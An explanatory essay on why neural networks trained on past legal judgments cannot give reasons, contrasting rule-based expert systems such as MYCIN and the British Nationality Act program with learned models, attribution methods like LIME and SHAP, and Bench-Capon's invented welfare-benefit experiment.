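# Why neural networks trained on past judgments cannot explain their conclusions, and how hybrid expert systems try to

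## Rule-based expert systems, learned models and two kinds of explanation

Computer programs can decide or predict whether a claimant qualifies for a pension, or which bacterium is making a patient ill. Most of these programs are either expert systems or neural networks. An expert system applies an expert's knowledge, usually through if-then rules that people have written. A neural network is a layered mathematical function with numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the function's outputs match a set of examples. In law and medicine, the examples are past judgments by judges, doctors or other experts, each pairing a set of facts with an outcome.

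An expert system can show every step that led to its answer, but it covers only what somebody has managed to put into rules. Neural networks can work in fields where nobody can state the rules, but they give no reasons for their answers. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to combine the two in hybrid systems, where some steps follow written rules and others are learned from data. Many of the experiments have been in law, partly because people expect judges to give reasons and partly because statutes already look much like rules.

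### Rules, the inference engine and the trace

Expert systems grew out of work at Stanford in the 1960s and 1970s and spread through business in the 1980s. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, took the word "expert" to imply narrow specialization as well as competence, and thought these programs often owed their success to that narrowness.

Such a program has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and the facts of the case. The inference engine is a general-purpose procedure that applies the rules to the facts, and it contains nothing about pensions or bacteria. Suppose a pension office writes four rules:

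1. A claimant is entitled to a pension if the claimant has reached pension age and has a full contribution record.
2. A claimant has reached pension age if he or she is 66 or older on the date of the claim.
3. A claimant has a full contribution record if paid years and credited years add up to at least 30.
4. Years in which the claimant cared full-time for a child under 12 count as credited years.

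Ana claims at 67, with 26 paid years and six years at home with a small child. The engine starts from the question of whether she is entitled and works backwards. Rule 1 concludes that a claimant is entitled, so its two conditions become the new goals. Rule 2 settles the first once the clerk enters Ana's age. Rule 3 settles the second using her paid years, which the clerk supplies, and her credited years, which come from rule 4. To apply rule 4, the engine prompts the clerk for the number of years Ana cared full-time for a child under 12.

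The clerk may well want to know why the program needs this. To answer "why do you ask?", the engine reads off the goals it is still pursuing. Years of care would count as credited years under rule 4. With 26 paid years, four more would complete the record under rule 3. A full record, together with the pension age already established, would give entitlement under rule 1. The clerk types "6", and since 26 + 6 = 32 the remaining rules fire. The program now holds this record:

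| Rule that fired | What it used | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Age 67 | Pension age reached |
| 4 | Six years of full-time care | Six credited years |
| 3 | 26 paid years, six credited years | Full contribution record |
| 1 | Pension age reached, full record | Entitled to a pension |

This record is the trace, which the program prints from the bottom row up to answer "How did you conclude this?" Nobody has to write or update the explanation separately. If the office changes rule 3 to require 35 years, the next trace contains the new figure.

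### How MYCIN explained itself, and what it left out

The model for this kind of explanation was MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on identifying and treating bacterial infections. Almost all commercial expert-system packages later adopted its method. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how the programmers built every rule from a library of 60 building blocks and wrote templates for the blocks so that the program could translate any rule into English. During a consultation, MYCIN also built a "history tree". Each node recorded a goal, such as identifying an organism, along with the rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded, and why any had failed.

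In question 15 of a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN displays rule 37: the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), so if the infection did not start in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", weighted 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family. Typing WHY again displays the rule one level up, which uses the family to find the organism's exact identity. HOW traces the reasoning in the other direction, so when the physician asks how the program established that the organism was facultative, MYCIN displays rule 27 with its certainty figures. Every trace of this kind ends at something the user typed in. When the physician asks the same about the gram stain, the reply is "You said so", with the number of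 the earlier question.

Clancey then tried to reuse the rules in a tutoring program, GUIDON, so that medical students could learn from rules that had come from experts. This went badly enough that he reconsidered the approach. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under 8. MYCIN could apply the rule and display it on request without any record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth.

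MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. It considered whether the patient had meningitis before considering whether the infection was bacterial because whoever wrote the rule had listed the conditions that way, for medical reasons that the rule did not record. It tried competing rules in the order in which people had entered them, which had no medical basis.

Clancey found much the same gap in the experts themselves, which suggests that careless programming was not to blame. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not explain why the rules were correct. On Clancey's account, physicians drop the intermediate steps with experience because those steps stay the same from patient to patient. There is also no obvious place to stop when putting the steps back. "Tetracycline discolours teeth" satisfies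 most people, but a complete account would have to go down to chemical bonding. Years later, Clancey recalled labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and thought a more accurate title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

Swartout reached a similar conclusion at MIT, working on a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Its explanation routines turned the program's code and execution record into English. If the patient had too much calcium in the blood, the explanation was that the program had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added the condition to a list. This was accurate but left out the medical reason for the reduction. A physician would want to hear that high calcium, like digitalis, makes stray parts of the heart more likely to take over the beat, so that the usual dose becomes dangerous. In informal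 trials in 1979, one user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The programmer needs such knowledge to write the code, but the program can run without it. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares this to baking a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

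Swartout's remedy, XPLAIN, used a second program to write the dosing program. The second program started from medical facts and general principles, such as giving a patient less of a drug if they have a condition that worsens its harmful effects. It recorded how it broke the goal of administering digitalis into steps, and XPLAIN drew its justifications from that record. This fills the gap, but somebody now has to write down the medical knowledge as well.

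### Process accounts and justifications

The word "explanation" has two meanings in these examples. A process account describes how the system produced its output, and it is faithful if the steps it describes did produce that output. A justification gives reasons that support the conclusion, whether or not the system used them to reach it. We judge a justification by whether its reasons are true and strong enough to support the conclusion.

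A system can describe how it reached a conclusion without justifying it, or the reverse. MYCIN's trace for tetracycline records the process without error but contains no justification. People commonly give a justification that doesn't describe their process. Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, notes that in grey areas, where many factors need weighing, experts often reach a conclusion first and fit it to their rules afterwards. Their reasons may be excellent, but they don't show how the experts reached the conclusion.

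Which kind of explanation matters depends on who is asking. A programmer hunting for an error needs the process account. A claimant who has lost will usually want the justification, because that is what she can challenge on appeal. But if she suspects that the office turned her down because of her surname, she needs the process account too, even if the reasons in the letter are sound. A satisfying explanation also need not be true. Clancey reports that medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it is still a good way to remember the sign.

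### Where written rules run out

Rule 4 in the pension example gives credit for years of full-time care. It is unclear whether a parent qualifies if they work on Saturdays, or if they share a house with the child's grandmother and she provides most of the care. The office could add a rule for each case, but then another family would have a case that the rules don't cover.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this problem open texture in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) recounts his example of gold. Chemists can define gold precisely, say by the lines in its spectrum. But if someone found a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, yet gave off a new kind of radiation, the earlier use of the word would not settle whether the substance was gold. Waismann distinguished this from ordinary vagueness. A vague word like "tall" can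 be made precise by specifying a height in metres, but no definition can remove open texture, because nobody can list in advance the cases that will cause trouble.

Gold may be a poor example, because many philosophers hold that words for natural kinds refer to whatever science finds the underlying nature to be, which for gold is an atomic number. On that view, what the word applies to is not left open. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the view's metaphysics. The objection hardly matters for law, since science is not going to discover an underlying nature of "good character".

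H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory; Bix (1991) traces it from Hart's *The Concept of Law* back to Waismann and Wittgenstein. Hart's standard example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Such a rule has a core of clear applications, surrounded by what Hart called a penumbra of uncertain ones. Lon Fuller objected in 1958 that the words of a rule never determine an outcome by themselves, even in apparently clear cases, because one also has to know what the rule is for. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits their exchange.

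Both views are a problem for an inference engine, Fuller's more so because an if-then rule contains the law's words but not its purpose. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, quote Hart's conclusion that applying a rule in the penumbra "cannot be a matter of deduction", yet these programs work by deduction. They describe two usual responses. A builder can restrict the program to easy cases, but then somebody must first sort the easy cases from the hard ones, and much of what makes legal reasoning interesting lies in the hard ones. Or the builder can leave the user to interpret every open term.

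### The British Nationality Act program

The best-known example of the second approach comes from Imperial College London. In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, with no expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result, which is written in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of statements of the form "A if B and C". Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled there, and the Prolog version follows that wording closely. About 150 rules, enough to cover the acquisition of citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules.

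The program had "why" and "how" commands like MYCIN's. In the sample session, the user asks about Peter, a boy born in May 1983, and the program confirms that he is a citizen under section 1.1 and displays the rule and the conditions he meets. This trace is much closer to a justification than anything MYCIN could print, because the rule it shows is Parliament's own. For an immigration official, Peter is a citizen because section 1.1 applies to him. The program doesn't contain Parliament's reasons for choosing that rule, but the official doesn't need to know them.

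The Act also contains vague phrases, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English", which it does not define. The program replaces each defined concept with its definition until only undefined ones are left. Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest way to handle the vague ones among these. The program assumes that the phrase applies and adds it to the answer as a condition, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They knew of a more ambitious method, deriving rules of thumb from earlier cases, but chose not to use it.

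This is hard to fault as an engineering decision, but it means the program offers no help at the point where a lawyer's expertise is needed. Bench-Capon and Visser observe that designs of this kind treat a condition like showing good cause for a late claim in the same way as one like being over 65. In both cases, the user simply tells the program whether the condition is true or false. Two officials could therefore answer differently about the same applicant and receive opposite conclusions, each with a flawless trace.

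The team handled discretion in a similar way. One clause allows the Secretary of State, in "special circumstances", to treat a limit of twelve months as six years. The team wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another with the extra condition that the Secretary of State decides to apply it. These rules are logically correct, but they give an applicant no idea what the Secretary of State will decide.

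### Discretion, and the labour of writing rules

Discretion is a decision maker's freedom to weigh the relevant factors without a rule that fixes the weights. In *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law*, Stranieri and Zeleznikow (2000), who built the Australian divorce system Split Up, count discretion as a separate form of open texture. The distinction is useful because judges can have discretion even when every word of a statute is clear. An Australian judge dividing a couple's property considers what each spouse contributed and what each will need. A programmer can put both factors into a rule, but the statute does not specify how many percentage points a given contribution is worth against a given need. Asking the judges helps little, since, as Stranieri and Zeleznikow point out, people who exercise discretion typically find it difficult to put their weights into words.

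Even where rules exist, somebody has to extract them. Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely avoided what the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck had called "the critical bottleneck" of getting knowledge out of experts, because the law was already written down. But once their program had grown to hundreds of rules, it was largely a matter of luck whether a change would be simple or force a major restructuring. In fields without a statute, a specialist has to interview the expert, code each rule, debug the whole set and repeat the process when the knowledge changes. If Aikenhead is right that experts often decide first and find the rule later, those interviews will also collect many justifications that never guided a decision.

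### Training a network on decided cases

Neural networks offered a way to avoid the interview. For example, a tribunal can apply the phrase "good cause for a late claim" without being able to define it. The developer collects old decisions and records facts about each, such as whether the claimant was in hospital or whether the office had sent a letter about the deadline, as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The developer also records the outcome, as 1 if the tribunal accepted the excuse and 0 if it refused. Bench-Capon and Visser remark that the need for numbers is a constraint. Yes-or-no facts are easy to convert, but for a fact with several unranked values, such as the type of illness, the developer must either invent a ranking or add an input for every value.

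The smallest possible network has one unit. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a number *p* between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂))

Suppose the weights start at 0.4 for hospital and −0.6 for the letter. A claimant who was in hospital and had received the letter gives a sum of −0.2 and an output of about 0.45, a slight lean towards refusal. The tribunal had accepted this excuse, so the right answer was 1 and the error is 0.55. Training then adjusts each weight to reduce the error, commonly by adding a fraction of the error times the input. With a fraction of one half, both weights rise by about 0.27, and the output for the same case rises to about 0.59. The procedure repeats this for each case, going through the whole file many times until the errors stop falling or are small enough to accept.

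Useful networks have at least one further layer of units between the facts and the output, so that facts can count in combination. Back-propagation works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to it, then corrects them all. Aikenhead explains that networks with three or more layers can in principle reproduce any pairing of inputs with outputs, except that they cannot produce two different outputs for the same input. If two judges decided identical facts differently, training settles on a compromise between them. Back-propagation also requires a known outcome for every example, which some areas of law cannot provide.

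A neural network can be trained on past judgments without anyone stating the rule behind them, or even believing that there is one. Once trained, it can also produce an answer from incomplete facts and for combinations of facts that never came up in the old cases. The method seems well suited to discretionary decisions, where the factors are known, their weights are not, and courts have records of many past outcomes. Stranieri and Zeleznikow proposed using it to recover from decided cases the weights that judges cannot state.

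### The claimed trade-off

The developer gives up the trace. People who think this is unavoidable speak of an explainability trade-off: the methods that predict best are the hardest to follow, so anyone who insists on an explainable system must accept more wrong answers. They argue that a person can follow only a handful of conditions at a time, while real decisions often depend on dozens of weak influences that alter one another's effect. On their view, a model simple enough to read has to leave most of those influences out, whereas a network can keep them all and predict a little better with each one. Where the true rule is short, like the age condition for a pension, the readable model loses no accuracy. Proponents expect it to lose the most where the rule is long or unknown, which is also where a developer would consider using a network, but the actual size of the loss has to be measured.

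## Why a network trained on decisions cannot give reasons

After training, the late-claim network consists of a few weights. A clerk can enter a claimant's facts, get 0.59, and print every multiplication and addition behind it. That printout is a faithful process account, as complete as any trace from MYCIN. It does not help a claimant who has lost, because no line of it is a condition she failed to meet. Several features of the training method and of legal records cause this, and removing one leaves the others in place.

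### Training on outcomes alone

Training compares the network's output with the recorded outcome and with nothing else. The reasons that the court or tribunal gave play no part.

Suppose two tribunals each excuse a late claim by someone who was in hospital. One holds that the claimant was too ill to fill in forms. The other holds that the office knew about the admission and should have extended the deadline. The training data records both cases as hospital 1, outcome 1, so a network that outputs 1 for them has no error to correct, whichever reason its weights resemble. The first reason would also excuse a claimant who became too ill to fill in forms while abroad, without the office knowing, but the second would not.

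A developer could add each tribunal's stated ground to the training data and train the network to predict that too. A lawyer might find the predicted ground useful, but it would be another output of unexplained weights, and the training would not make the predicted outcome depend on it.

Hunter (1996), in *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks*, accepted that networks "can't explain worth a damn" and advised law firms to use them for quick estimates in matters such as bail, sentencing or the property split in a divorce. He defended this advice with the American legal realists' view that judges often fail to state what moved them. If so, a commercial developer needs to know how judges actually decide and can ignore the reasons they give. That defence is reasonable for a lawyer working out a client's chances, but a tribunal that owes the claimant an explanation cannot use it.

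### How many rules fit the same cases

Take a file with only two cases. A claimant who was in hospital and received no letter had her excuse accepted, and a claimant who was not in hospital and did receive the letter had his refused. Four different rules agree with both decisions, and they disagree about everyone else:

| Accept the excuse if the claimant | In hospital, got the letter | Not in hospital, no letter |
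|---|---|---|
| was in hospital | Accept | Refuse |
| got no letter | Refuse | Accept |
| was in hospital and got no letter | Refuse | Refuse |
| was in hospital or got no letter | Accept | Accept |

Each rule implies a different reason for the past decisions, and nothing in the file can establish which reason the tribunals had in mind.

More facts make this much worse. With 10 yes-or-no facts there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible cases, and a decision function is any table that gives an answer for each. If the office has records of 400 distinct cases, the answers to the other 624 are still open. Each open answer has two possible values, so 2^624 functions match every recorded decision. That is roughly 7 followed by 187 zeros.

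Most of these functions are absurd, but training tends to produce ones that give similar answers to similar cases, which is why networks can predict new cases at all. This tendency has no connection with the law, however, and the rules in the table above are all about equally simple. Aikenhead notes that the number of hidden units (those between the inputs and the output), the size of the training steps and even the order of the examples can affect how a network classifies cases. Two developers with the same 400 cases could therefore build networks that give different answers for the next claimant.

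Testing a network on decided cases that the developer held back rules out the functions that get those cases wrong, but it leaves open how the remaining combinations should be decided. A researcher can check whether an accurate network has also found the right conditions only in a field where those conditions are known, so Bench-Capon used an invented welfare benefit for this test in the 1990s. Even a file with all 1,024 combinations would give only the outcomes, not the reasons for them. For example, hospital patients would win whether the ground was illness or the office's knowledge.

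### Weights that count only in combination

Perhaps one could read the reasons from the weights. Hunter gives an example of a single unit that decides bail from two facts. A violent crime has a weight of 0.75 and prior convictions have a weight of 0.65. If the total exceeds 1, the unit fires, which means no bail. A defendant with both facts scores 1.4 and stays in custody, while a defendant with only one falls short of the threshold and gets bail.

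Violence and the convictions were both necessary for the decision, although the weights make violence seem slightly more important. With weights of 0.9 and 0.2, the unit would make the same decision as before in each of the four possible cases, but violence would appear to count for more than four times as much as the convictions.

With two inputs, a patient reader can still work out that the rule is "violent and previously convicted". Hidden units make this harder. Suppose a late claimant has an old and a new address on file. She missed the office's letter if it went to one address while she was living at the other. A letter to the new address weakens her excuse if she lived there and strengthens it if she didn't. A single unit can't represent this, because the weight on an input shifts the result in the same direction for every claimant. Aikenhead mentions the general form of this problem,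 which computer scientists call XOR, as the classic case that needs another layer.

Two hidden units are enough, and they can solve the problem in more than one way. In one solution, which a lawyer could follow, one hidden unit fires if she lived at the new address and the letter went to the old one, the other fires in the opposite situation, and the output fires if either does. In another solution, the first hidden unit fires if at least one of "lived at the new address" and "letter went to the new address" is true, the second fires only if both are, and the output fires when the first is on and the second is off. This also gives the right answer every time, but neither hidden unit matches an argument anyone would make before a tribunal.

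Training rewards the two solutions equally, and real networks usually end up with fractional weights that match neither. Aikenhead explains that only the inputs and outputs of the common type of network stand for anything in the world, while the hidden units help with the arithmetic. The network's knowledge of addresses is spread over all the weights, so a developer can't point to where the condition is stored.

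### Averaging judges who disagree

Courts also decide like cases differently. Suppose two divorces have the same recorded facts, and one judge awards the wife 55% of the property while another awards 65%. The network has to give one answer, *a*, for both. Developers commonly train networks to minimise the squared error, which for *n* cases with the same facts and outcomes *y*₁ to *y*ₙ is

*S*(*a*) = (*y*₁ − *a*)² + … + (*y*ₙ − *a*)²

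The slope of *S* with respect to *a* is −2[(*y*₁ − *a*) + … + (*y*ₙ − *a*)]. It is zero when *na* = *y*₁ + … + *y*ₙ, that is, when *a* is the mean of the outcomes. The second derivative, 2*n*, is positive, so this is a minimum. For the two divorces the best answer is 60%, with a total squared error of 25 + 25 = 50. Choosing either judge's figure would give 0 + 100 = 100.

The same holds for judges in general. If *Y* is the award and *x* the recorded facts, the expected squared error of answering *a* is

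E[(*Y* − *a*)² | *x*] = Var(*Y* | *x*) + (E[*Y* | *x*] − *a*)²

Training can shrink only the second term, by moving *a* towards the average award for those facts. The variance term measures how much judges differ on the same facts, and no choice of weights reduces it.

If one judge awarded the wife 55% and another awarded 65% on similar facts, a network may output the average, 60%, which neither judge awarded or defended. The first judge may have treated the wife's years at home as equal to the husband's earnings, while the second may have given more weight to her future care of the children. These two arguments cannot be averaged into a reason for 60%. The same problem arises with yes-or-no outcomes. If seven tribunals in ten accepted an excuse, the network's best output is 0.7. That is a good forecast of how tribunals will divide, but it does not represent any tribunal's reasoning, because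 each one decided either to accept the excuse or to reject it.

Aikenhead objected to this kind of compromise in reply to Lothar Philipps, a legal theorist who proposed neural networks for dividing damages after car accidents. Philipps thought a network that balanced conflicting rules would reach a result that "cannot be totally unjust". Aikenhead answered that one of the rules might itself be unjust, and that courts often don't compromise. In 1976, for instance, the High Court of Australia faced two conflicting lines of authority on judicial bias and had to reject one completely. A developer who wants to avoid such compromises must keep contradictory cases out of the training file, but Aikenhead saw no clear way to tell whether two cases conflict when they differ in more than one respect.

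Stranieri and Zeleznikow do not mention Aikenhead's objection, but their account of discretion amounts to a reply. In most fields a contradictory example suggests a recording error, but we should expect some contradiction where judges have discretion, because the law lets each judge weigh the factors differently. Stranieri and Zeleznikow therefore removed only the decisions that family-law experts considered mistaken.

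This answer works well for percentages. If the law permits anything from 55% to 65%, 60% is a sensible forecast and probably a fair settlement. It does not work for the High Court's problem, where the court had to choose between conflicting lines of authority. Even for percentages, it shows that the number is reasonable but gives no argument for it.

Hunter suggested giving the network the judge's name as an input, so that it could predict different outcomes for otherwise identical cases. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested a version of this on 18,937 French appeal rulings about where children should live after a separation. French law lists considerations for these decisions but doesn't say how to weigh them. Models trained on one judge's rulings consistently beat a model trained on everyone's, although the pooled model had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The best single-judge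 models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the pooled model. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives that it finds.)

The 92.85% figure comes from the best performers, so it overstates the typical gain, and a judge who nearly always chooses the mother is easy to predict. Still, what the models learned about one judge did not carry over to others, which is hard to explain if all the judges weigh the facts alike. Knowing the judge removes some of the averaging across judges. But no court could write "your case went to a judge who favours mothers" in its judgment, even where that best explains the result.

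### Facts from the judge's own account

The developer usually has to take the facts from the judgment, because it is the only public source. Judges write judgments to support a decision, so they select and describe the facts with the outcome in mind. Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that published cases leave out the factual record and usually some of the lawyers' written arguments.

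*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. The models were given a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model, told to leave out the result, had extracted from the judgment. Human annotators still found hints of the result in about a quarter of the test claims.

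The best readable model used 5,000 three-word phrases and scored 62.3 on macro-F1, which averages F1 over wins, losses and other outcomes. Watson and colleagues then had a language model pick out phrases that revealed the result, such as "claimant failed to". It found 200, and a model trained on those alone scored 56.1. Two employment-law specialists who read the same summaries scored about 51.

On these figures, a program can beat specialists largely by using the way judges write about people who have lost. However, the score fell only to 61.6 when the program was retrained on the text without the 200 phrases, so it did not need those shortcuts to score well. This is less reassuring if the phrases were poorly chosen. A law professor who checked a sample agreed with the language model only 53% of the time, so some giveaways probably remain in the text.

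Language models add another source of leaks, because they may have read about the ruling itself. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that had to forecast a federal appeal over social security benefits as if it were two weeks before the decision in January 2018. The model gave the losing outcome a probability of exactly zero, and all five claims in its supporting reasoning described the court's actual decision. When later court records were blocked, the probability rose to 0.15. This was an extreme case, and legal forecasts showed less leakage on average than the other kinds tested.

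Most disputes never reach a judgment. Suppose 100 hospital patients claim late. The clerk accepts 90 of them at once, and the 10 doubtful ones go to the tribunal, which refuses 8. In total, 92% of the patients succeeded, but only 20% of those in the tribunal's file did. A network trained on that file may learn that being in hospital counts against a claimant, which would be accurate for the tribunal's cases but a ridiculous reason to refuse a claim.

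In the standard economic account of this filtering, a 1984 model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, parties go to trial when they disagree enough about who will win, so uncertain cases are overrepresented at trial. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, studied 102,721 American civil cases, a third of which settled. They found that cases that lasted longer were harder to predict from their first filing onwards, which fits the model. Bail data have a different gap, which Zeleznikow (2023) explains in *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning*. Researchers can see whether the defendants whom judges released went on to commit crimes, but not what the detained ones would have done if released.

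### Accurate predictions from irrelevant features

A network could avoid all these problems with its data and still predict from facts that no court may rely on. Around 2011 the legal analytics company Lex Machina and researchers at Stanford built a model of intellectual property lawsuits that ignored the merits. Surdeanu, Nallapati and colleagues describe it in *Risk Analysis for Intellectual Property Litigation*. The model used only the records of the people involved, such as how often each party, lawyer and law firm had won and how often each judge and district had favoured plaintiffs, and the outcomes of linked cases running at the same time. It was right 64.0% of the time, against 52.4% for always predicting that the plaintiff wins. According to Zeleznikow, the judge's identity contributed most, followed by the plaintiff's law firm, and the system could not explain a prediction in terms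 that a lawyer would recognise as legal.

*Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) predicted each justice's vote from the other justices' votes in the same case and the Court's voting record, without any information about the law or the dispute. The method beat both legal experts and programs that took the content of cases into account, but it can't forecast a case before the other justices have voted. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) used only information available before each decision and predicted 70.2% of outcomes correctly over two centuries. It used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

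Text-based models can pick up stranger signals. *Knowledge is Power* (2022) examined Legal-BERT, a language model trained on legal text, using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model linked an opening square bracket to violations of five articles of the Convention, and the word "the" to violations of Article 5, which protects liberty. Training can remove such signals once somebody has noticed them. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked experts to identify information that predicted outcomes but had no legal relevance, and trained models not to depend on it. The models then agreed better with the passages that experts had marked as reasons.

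Ideally, a model for a common-law system would also draw on the right earlier cases. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) found that even when models predicted correctly, the correlation between the precedents that influenced them and the relevant precedents was below 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Recent forecasts are more careful about timing. Lera and colleagues predicted whether a case would end in a win, a loss or a settlement using only documents already filed, and tested their model on later cases than those it was trained on. It was right 61% of the time, against 45% for always guessing settlement. For about one document in twenty, it put the chance of a win or a loss above 90%, and at least 95% of those predictions were right. The identities of judges and law firms added little once the model had the case record and similar past cases. They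 added more in Lex Machina's model, perhaps because it had no information about the merits and the participants' records stood in for it.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, forecast every case argued in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated how well they did.

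Judges may even be influenced by a legally irrelevant feature. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some judges had read about a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation, others about one who mocked the tribunal. The difference had no bearing on the legal question, but the judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had. A network trained on the judges' decisions would have had to give weight to sympathy to predict them well. It would then have described those judges better than any legal argument, but an accurate explanation of its conclusions would have cited sympathy, which a court could not accept as a reason.

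### What LIME and SHAP return

The usual remedy is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its influence on a prediction. The idea goes back at least to PROLEXS, a Dutch legal expert system from around 1990 that contained neural networks. Aikenhead reports that its developers considered showing users the factors that counted for and against a result, but found this unsatisfactory because users would still have to work out for themselves why those factors justified the result.

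The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the network and fits a simple weighted sum to the answers, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation. SHAP uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings. It starts from a baseline, adds the facts one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change each fact makes. These averages always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

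Hunter's bail unit shows what these scores leave out. Take a defendant with a violent crime and prior convictions, let 1 mean refusal, and use a defendant with neither fact as the baseline. The table compares Hunter's rule with a harsher court that refuses bail if either fact is present:

| Order of adding the facts | Refuse only if both are present | Refuse if either is present |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, then convictions | Violence 0, convictions 1 | Violence 1, convictions 0 |
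| Convictions, then violence | Violence 1, convictions 0 | Violence 0, convictions 1 |
| Average (the SHAP scores) | Violence 0.5, convictions 0.5 | Violence 0.5, convictions 0.5 |

The scores are the same under both rules, yet if an appeal court quashes the old convictions, the defendant gets bail under Hunter's rule and stays in custody under the harsher one. A different baseline can distinguish the rules. If the baseline is a defendant with a violent crime but no convictions, the convictions score 1 under Hunter's rule and 0 under the harsher one. Even then, the scores do not show how the facts combine. LIME has the same limitation, because a weighted sum contains no "and" or "or". Hunter suggested changing one fact at a time to see whether the answer changes. This also distinguishes the two rules here, but under the harsher one, neither fact appears to have made any difference. Extracting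 whole rules from the network is a more ambitious approach to the same problem.

Attribution is still useful as a partial account of how the network reached its conclusion. A claimant who suspects that her surname counted against her would want to see its score, and a developer would want to know about the square bracket. But the score for a surname and the score for a missed deadline are the same kind of number, and neither method shows which of the two the law allows as a reason.

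Lera and colleagues used SHAP on their model of civil cases and found that the five most influential inputs all recorded how often plaintiffs had won in the past cases whose documents most resembled the current one's. They compare this to the way lawyers reason by analogy, and Aikenhead allows that anyone who thinks past results are enough to justify a decision could accept such an explanation. But in most courts, a lawyer who relies on a precedent has to name the case and say how it resembles the present one, so that the other side can argue that the likeness is superficial. A plaintiff win rate among the 50 most similar files does not identify a particular case or likeness for the other side to dispute.

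## Accurate networks that missed the legal conditions

*Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) tested whether accurate networks also learn the right conditions. Bench-Capon wrote a program that generated past decisions from the rules of an invented welfare benefit, and gave the networks only the facts and outcomes. Because Bench-Capon knew all the conditions and how they combined, it was possible to check how much of this the networks had learned.

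### The hospital-visit benefit

The invented benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet all six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
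5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within 50 miles if the patient is an in-patient, or further away than that if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve inputs cover these conditions, because each contribution year needs a separate input. Bench-Capon added 52 inputs that had no effect on the outcome, because a developer who doesn't understand the subject has to include all the data on file.

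The conditions represent different types found in real benefits. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues rank them by how hard they should be to learn. The spouse condition is the easiest, because it is a single yes-or-no fact. The age condition is harder, because the threshold depends on the claimant's sex. The distance condition is the hardest, because a journey of 70 miles counts in favour of one claimant and against another. This is the same XOR pattern as the two addresses in the late-claim example.

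The program produced 2,400 training cases. Half of them met every condition. The other 1,200 formed six groups of 200, each designed to fail a particular condition, with random values for everything else. Most of these cases therefore failed other conditions too. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers and tested them on 2,000 new cases from the same program. They got 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% right, which most developers working with real cases would have accepted without further testing.

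### Varying age and sex alone

Bench-Capon then built a set of claimants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for both men and women. The output should have stayed at 0 until age 60 for women and 65 for men, then jumped to 1. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, it stayed close to 1 at every age, so they would have awarded the benefit even to a five-year-old who met the other conditions.

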